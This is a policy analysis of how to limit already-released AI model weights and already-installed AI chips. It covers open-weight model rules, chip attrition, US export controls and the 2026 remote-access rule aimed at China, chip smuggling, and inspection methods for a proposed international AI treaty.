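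The government would still have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere, for example, made Composer 2 by further training a Moonshot AI base model in the United States. A rule covering every model derived from a Chinese one would require contractors to have records of each model's ancestry, including any distillation, but a little fine-tuning might be enough to evade a rule that covered only the original weights. A freeze on dangerous models would need a similar rule for modified copies, but it should judge them by what they can do rather than where their developers are based.

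The report also recommends a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared facilities for testing and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren calls for this kind of support because companies will keep choosing Chinese models if they have no good domestic alternative. A safe and competitive replacement would also help a government persuade companies to give up a dangerous model. But every new release adds weights that nobody can recall, so the programme would have to test each model for harmful abilities before publishing it.

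### What still works after release

| Measure | Effect on weights already released | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by websites | Makes copies harder to find | Users can upload them elsewhere |
| Rules for contractors and other large users | Can end much of the commercial use | Don't affect private holders |
| Possession ban | Lets police act on copies they find | Police usually need another reason to search |
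| Limits on chips | Can restrict the use of very large models | Small models run on home computers |
| Testing before release | None | May miss a dangerous ability |
| Hosted access before any download | None | Developer must be willing to keep the weights private |

Limits on chips work best against models that need a lot of memory. The 500-gigabyte model would need at least seven 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold its weights. A government that controlled access to such chips could make it hard to serve the model to many users. The limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty would still let someone run a copy outside a monitored building. Someone could also run it slowly on a computer with enough ordinary memory. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on one home graphics card, so controls on data-centre chips would not affect it.

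Before releasing a new model's weights, a developer could offer the model only through hosted access for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if it finds no serious danger. If it found one, it could still switch the model off. Businesses and researchers would lose some of the benefits of open weights during the delay, and the delay would work only if nobody stole the weights in the meantime. Lawmakers who want to exempt existing models but be able to withdraw them later would therefore need to stop the release of the most dangerous weights before the rest of a freeze begins.

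## Chips already installed

Officials can count, move and seize AI chips much more easily than downloaded weights. But chips wear out slowly. At the rate of hardware faults that Meta reported for one large cluster, half of a frozen stock would still be running after seven years.

### How long chips last

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta blamed faulty processors for 148 of the stoppages and the processors' memory for another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3 per cent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. The stock equation then gives a half-life of

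ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.91) ≈ 7.3 years

The true half-life could be much longer, because a restart or repair can clear some faults. Meta did not say how many chips it scrapped, but if only half the faults were permanent, the stock would lose about 4.5 per cent a year and take 15 years to halve. However, Meta's chips were new, and older ones may fail more often.

Chips can keep working after better ones come out, but companies often retire them before they fail. Since 2025 Meta has assumed in its accounts that most of its servers last 5.5 years, while Amazon has cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five because AI technology is changing so fast. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry complained that technology companies were extending these lifetimes even though new chips come out every two or three years.

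Owners retire working chips mainly because new ones do more with the same electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which costs about $980 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If a newer chip does three times as much work for the same power and the building cannot get more electricity, replacing its H100s would triple its output, so the owner may scrap them. Under a freeze there would be no newer chips to install, and the owner would keep each H100 for as long as it earned more than it cost to run. Old coal plants stayed open for the same reason. The range of 7 to 15 years is therefore a better estimate of how long chips would stay in use under a freeze than the five or six years in company accounts. With either lifespan, training methods improve much faster than chips fail.

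### Buying ahead of export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules cover exports and later transfers, so Chinese companies could keep running the chips they already had. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the rules took effect.

Nvidia then designed a slower version for China, the A800. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The companies feared new restrictions, which arrived two months later.

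The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new US export rules in mid-October. They were due to take effect 30 days later, on 17 November, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). That would have given Nvidia a month to ship as many A800s as it could. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. Without a licence, Nvidia could no longer deliver A800s ordered for 2024.

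Buyers also rushed to order the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. On 9 April the US government began requiring licences for them. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The government reversed the decision in July. In both cases, the sudden cut-off stopped delivery of chips already ordered, whereas Canada honoured every application submitted in time under its handgun freeze.

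### The Chinese stock and smuggling

China's total stock of AI chips is uncertain. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that China had about 15 per cent of the computing power in the AI clusters Epoch could identify, and the United States about 75 per cent. Those were only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners of banned chips have good reason to hide them.

Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024. An H20 performs about 15 per cent as many operations a second as an H100, so a million would provide roughly the training power of 150,000 H100s. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those matched the H100, smuggling added about as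 much training power as Nvidia's lawful sales.

Smuggling on that scale would outweigh attrition for years. If 140,000 chips were smuggled in and 9 per cent of the stock failed each year, the stock would level off at about 1.6 million, however small it was at the start. Smuggling may have been lower the next year. Banned chips worth $1 billion entered China between April and about July 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. At about $31,000 each, the price the draft treaty implies for an H100, that would be 32,000 chips in three months, and fewer at black-market prices.

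The stock of installed chips can also grow legally. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review, though it limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold in the US. China also makes its own AI chips, but Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says they still cannot supply enough capacity for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether they can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems.

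### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without importing them. The 2023 rules banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. As demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

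A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this way around the export controls (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. If the data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS assumes the supplier knew.

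BIS measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,840. The threshold is a score of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model that the treaty would ban.

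The threshold applies to each data centre, but sites that pool their computing count as one. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of several separate sites to serve its customers, but connecting the sites for a single training run would bring them under the rule. BIS exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

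### Contracts and chips already in place

A contract signed before the rule protects a Chinese customer only temporarily. Operators that were already providing more than the threshold amount have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA. BIS will decide each case individually. Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

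A change in how installed chips are used can require permission, even if the chips stay where they are. If a data centre in Malaysia has served only local banks and starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese AI company, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change as a new transfer. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that this can bring chips installed long ago under the rule. A freeze on AI chips could work the same way, letting owners continue their existing work but requiring approval for anything more dangerous.

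Operators who continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), which also notes that the rule leaves open what happens to an operator that applies and gets no answer within 90 days. The threat of restrictions is serious for a company that needs new chips every year, but less so for one content with the chips it has.

Some operators may get no protection. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered chips exported for a data centre that provided more than half its computing to a Chinese company. It has asked anyone who broke that rule to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator in this position might hesitate to apply for a licence, since the application could reveal three years of violations. American gun owners had a similar reason to avoid registering.

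BIS had been more lenient earlier in the year. In guidance issued on 31 May, it reminded exporters that the 2023 controls covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But "until further notice", it did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had. The November rule replaced this open-ended exemption with a 90-day deadline for the largest services to Chinese companies.

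BIS may also lack the legal power to enforce all of this. It used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the agency's authority is unclear. If a court ruled that BIS lacks this authority, existing rentals could continue until Congress acted.

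### Moonshot's expected delay

Moonshot AI trains its models on rented chips, mostly outside China. A person familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that it usually leaves about six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally follow in about January 2027, but the same person thought it could slip to around mid-2027.

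This forecast is based on one anonymous account and assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not require. BIS could grant licences, and Moonshot could still rent smaller amounts of capacity. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, though the rule applies there too. It has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

American companies have also caused delays by making distillation harder, which has slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, whose next large model was already late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation will affect the next updates to existing models sooner, while the chip rule will have more effect on the large training runs behind new models. If he is right, the full effect of the chip rule won't be visible until well into 2027.

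### Finding the chips

The US rule depends on who uses a chip, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would control what everyone uses chips for, so governments would first have to find them. Intelligence agencies and police would search by combining sales and shipping records, compulsory declarations, power-use measurements, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports.

Each method would find some chips and miss others. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so an electricity company would notice it. Sixteen H100s use about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. Sales records cover small buyers too, but don't always show who ends up using a chip. Investigators recently found some of Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote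 access*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their power use. Officials could then check one against the other.

The treaty would require owners to move any group of more than 16 chips to a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need continuous access to these chips to confirm that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking, so inspectors could visit less often.

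Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse to take part and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also doubt that governments could control chips remotely without finding them first, because an owner could decline to install the software update that added the controls.

### Why the number of hidden chips matters

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so monitoring new chips is not enough, even if factories make so many that the old ones soon become a small share of the total. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors miss 1 per cent, or 100,000. If the total then grows tenfold and inspectors monitor every new chip, the unmonitored share falls to 0.1 per cent, but there are still 100,000 unmonitored chips. Working together, they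 could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

The argument is sound for chips that one owner can use together. It is weaker for chips scattered among thousands of owners who don't cooperate, which is why the treaty allows groups of up to 16 chips. But scattered chips can work together over the internet. A hundred groups of 16 would reach the limit in about 18 days if they trained as efficiently as chips in one building. In practice they would be slower, because they would have to keep exchanging large amounts of data. The treaty could count connected groups as one, as the US rule does with data centres, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

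### What inspectors could do now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for countries to check on each other. Physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also have a long record in other fields. Most of the other methods would need years of research first.

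A chip could prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds would be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. If the owner extracted the key, another device closer to the server could answer in the chip's place.

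Checking what a chip does is harder than checking where it is. Inspectors could compare an owner's records with the work the chips had time to do, and repeat some of the calculations. But they would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the results. Power use alone is a poor guide, because a government could disguise its training as ordinary use.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections more promising. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. Text takes up little space, so customers could still use models running on the chips. Training a model across many such groups would require sending updates between them. One full update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Developers can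 compress updates or share them less often, so inspectors would have to set the limit with a wide margin. The method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the owner's code.

A security device fitted to existing chips could give inspectors more detail by saving samples of a chip's memory. It could also control which other chips that chip communicated with, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Governments would still have to trust whoever made the device.

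### Cost and intrusion

The limit of 16 H100s would affect many owners who could not build a leading model. A university department with 24 could keep 16 and move eight, or move all of them and use them remotely. A hospital might have to send private records to a building where foreign inspectors worked. The American programme to remove Huawei equipment shows that even willing and fully funded companies can take years to move hardware. A higher limit would spare more of these owners but also leave larger groups of chips unmonitored.

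Inspectors could also learn commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the treaty to impose costs on industry and financial markets and require America to give up its lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. For someone who considers that very unlikely, a register of large data centres would be a more reasonable first step, since it would cover most of the powerful chips while involving far fewer owners.

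Scher and Thiergart believe governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, given enough political will. The main obstacle to inspections today is therefore getting permission to enter the buildings where the chips are installed. As chips spread to more countries, more governments have to give that permission.

### How quickly a government could break the limits

Other critics might object that the treaty is too lenient because it leaves chips intact. A government could expel the inspectors and begin a forbidden training run the same day, much as North Korea restarted its frozen plutonium programme. If governments instead destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far longer to intervene.

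The warning time depends on the sizes of the site and the training run. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take less than three days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A run a hundred times as large would take them about 290 days, but a million chips could finish it in 29 days. Governments could therefore gain time by limiting how many chips any country kept in one place, or by putting some of its chips in other countries.

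Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because destroying them would also take away the AI that people already use. They are optimistic that strong inspections and willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop a country that broke it. This optimism is easier to justify for a small country than for the United States or China, which would lead the treaty and have most of the chips. For those two, the best protection may be that each knows the other could restart just as quickly.
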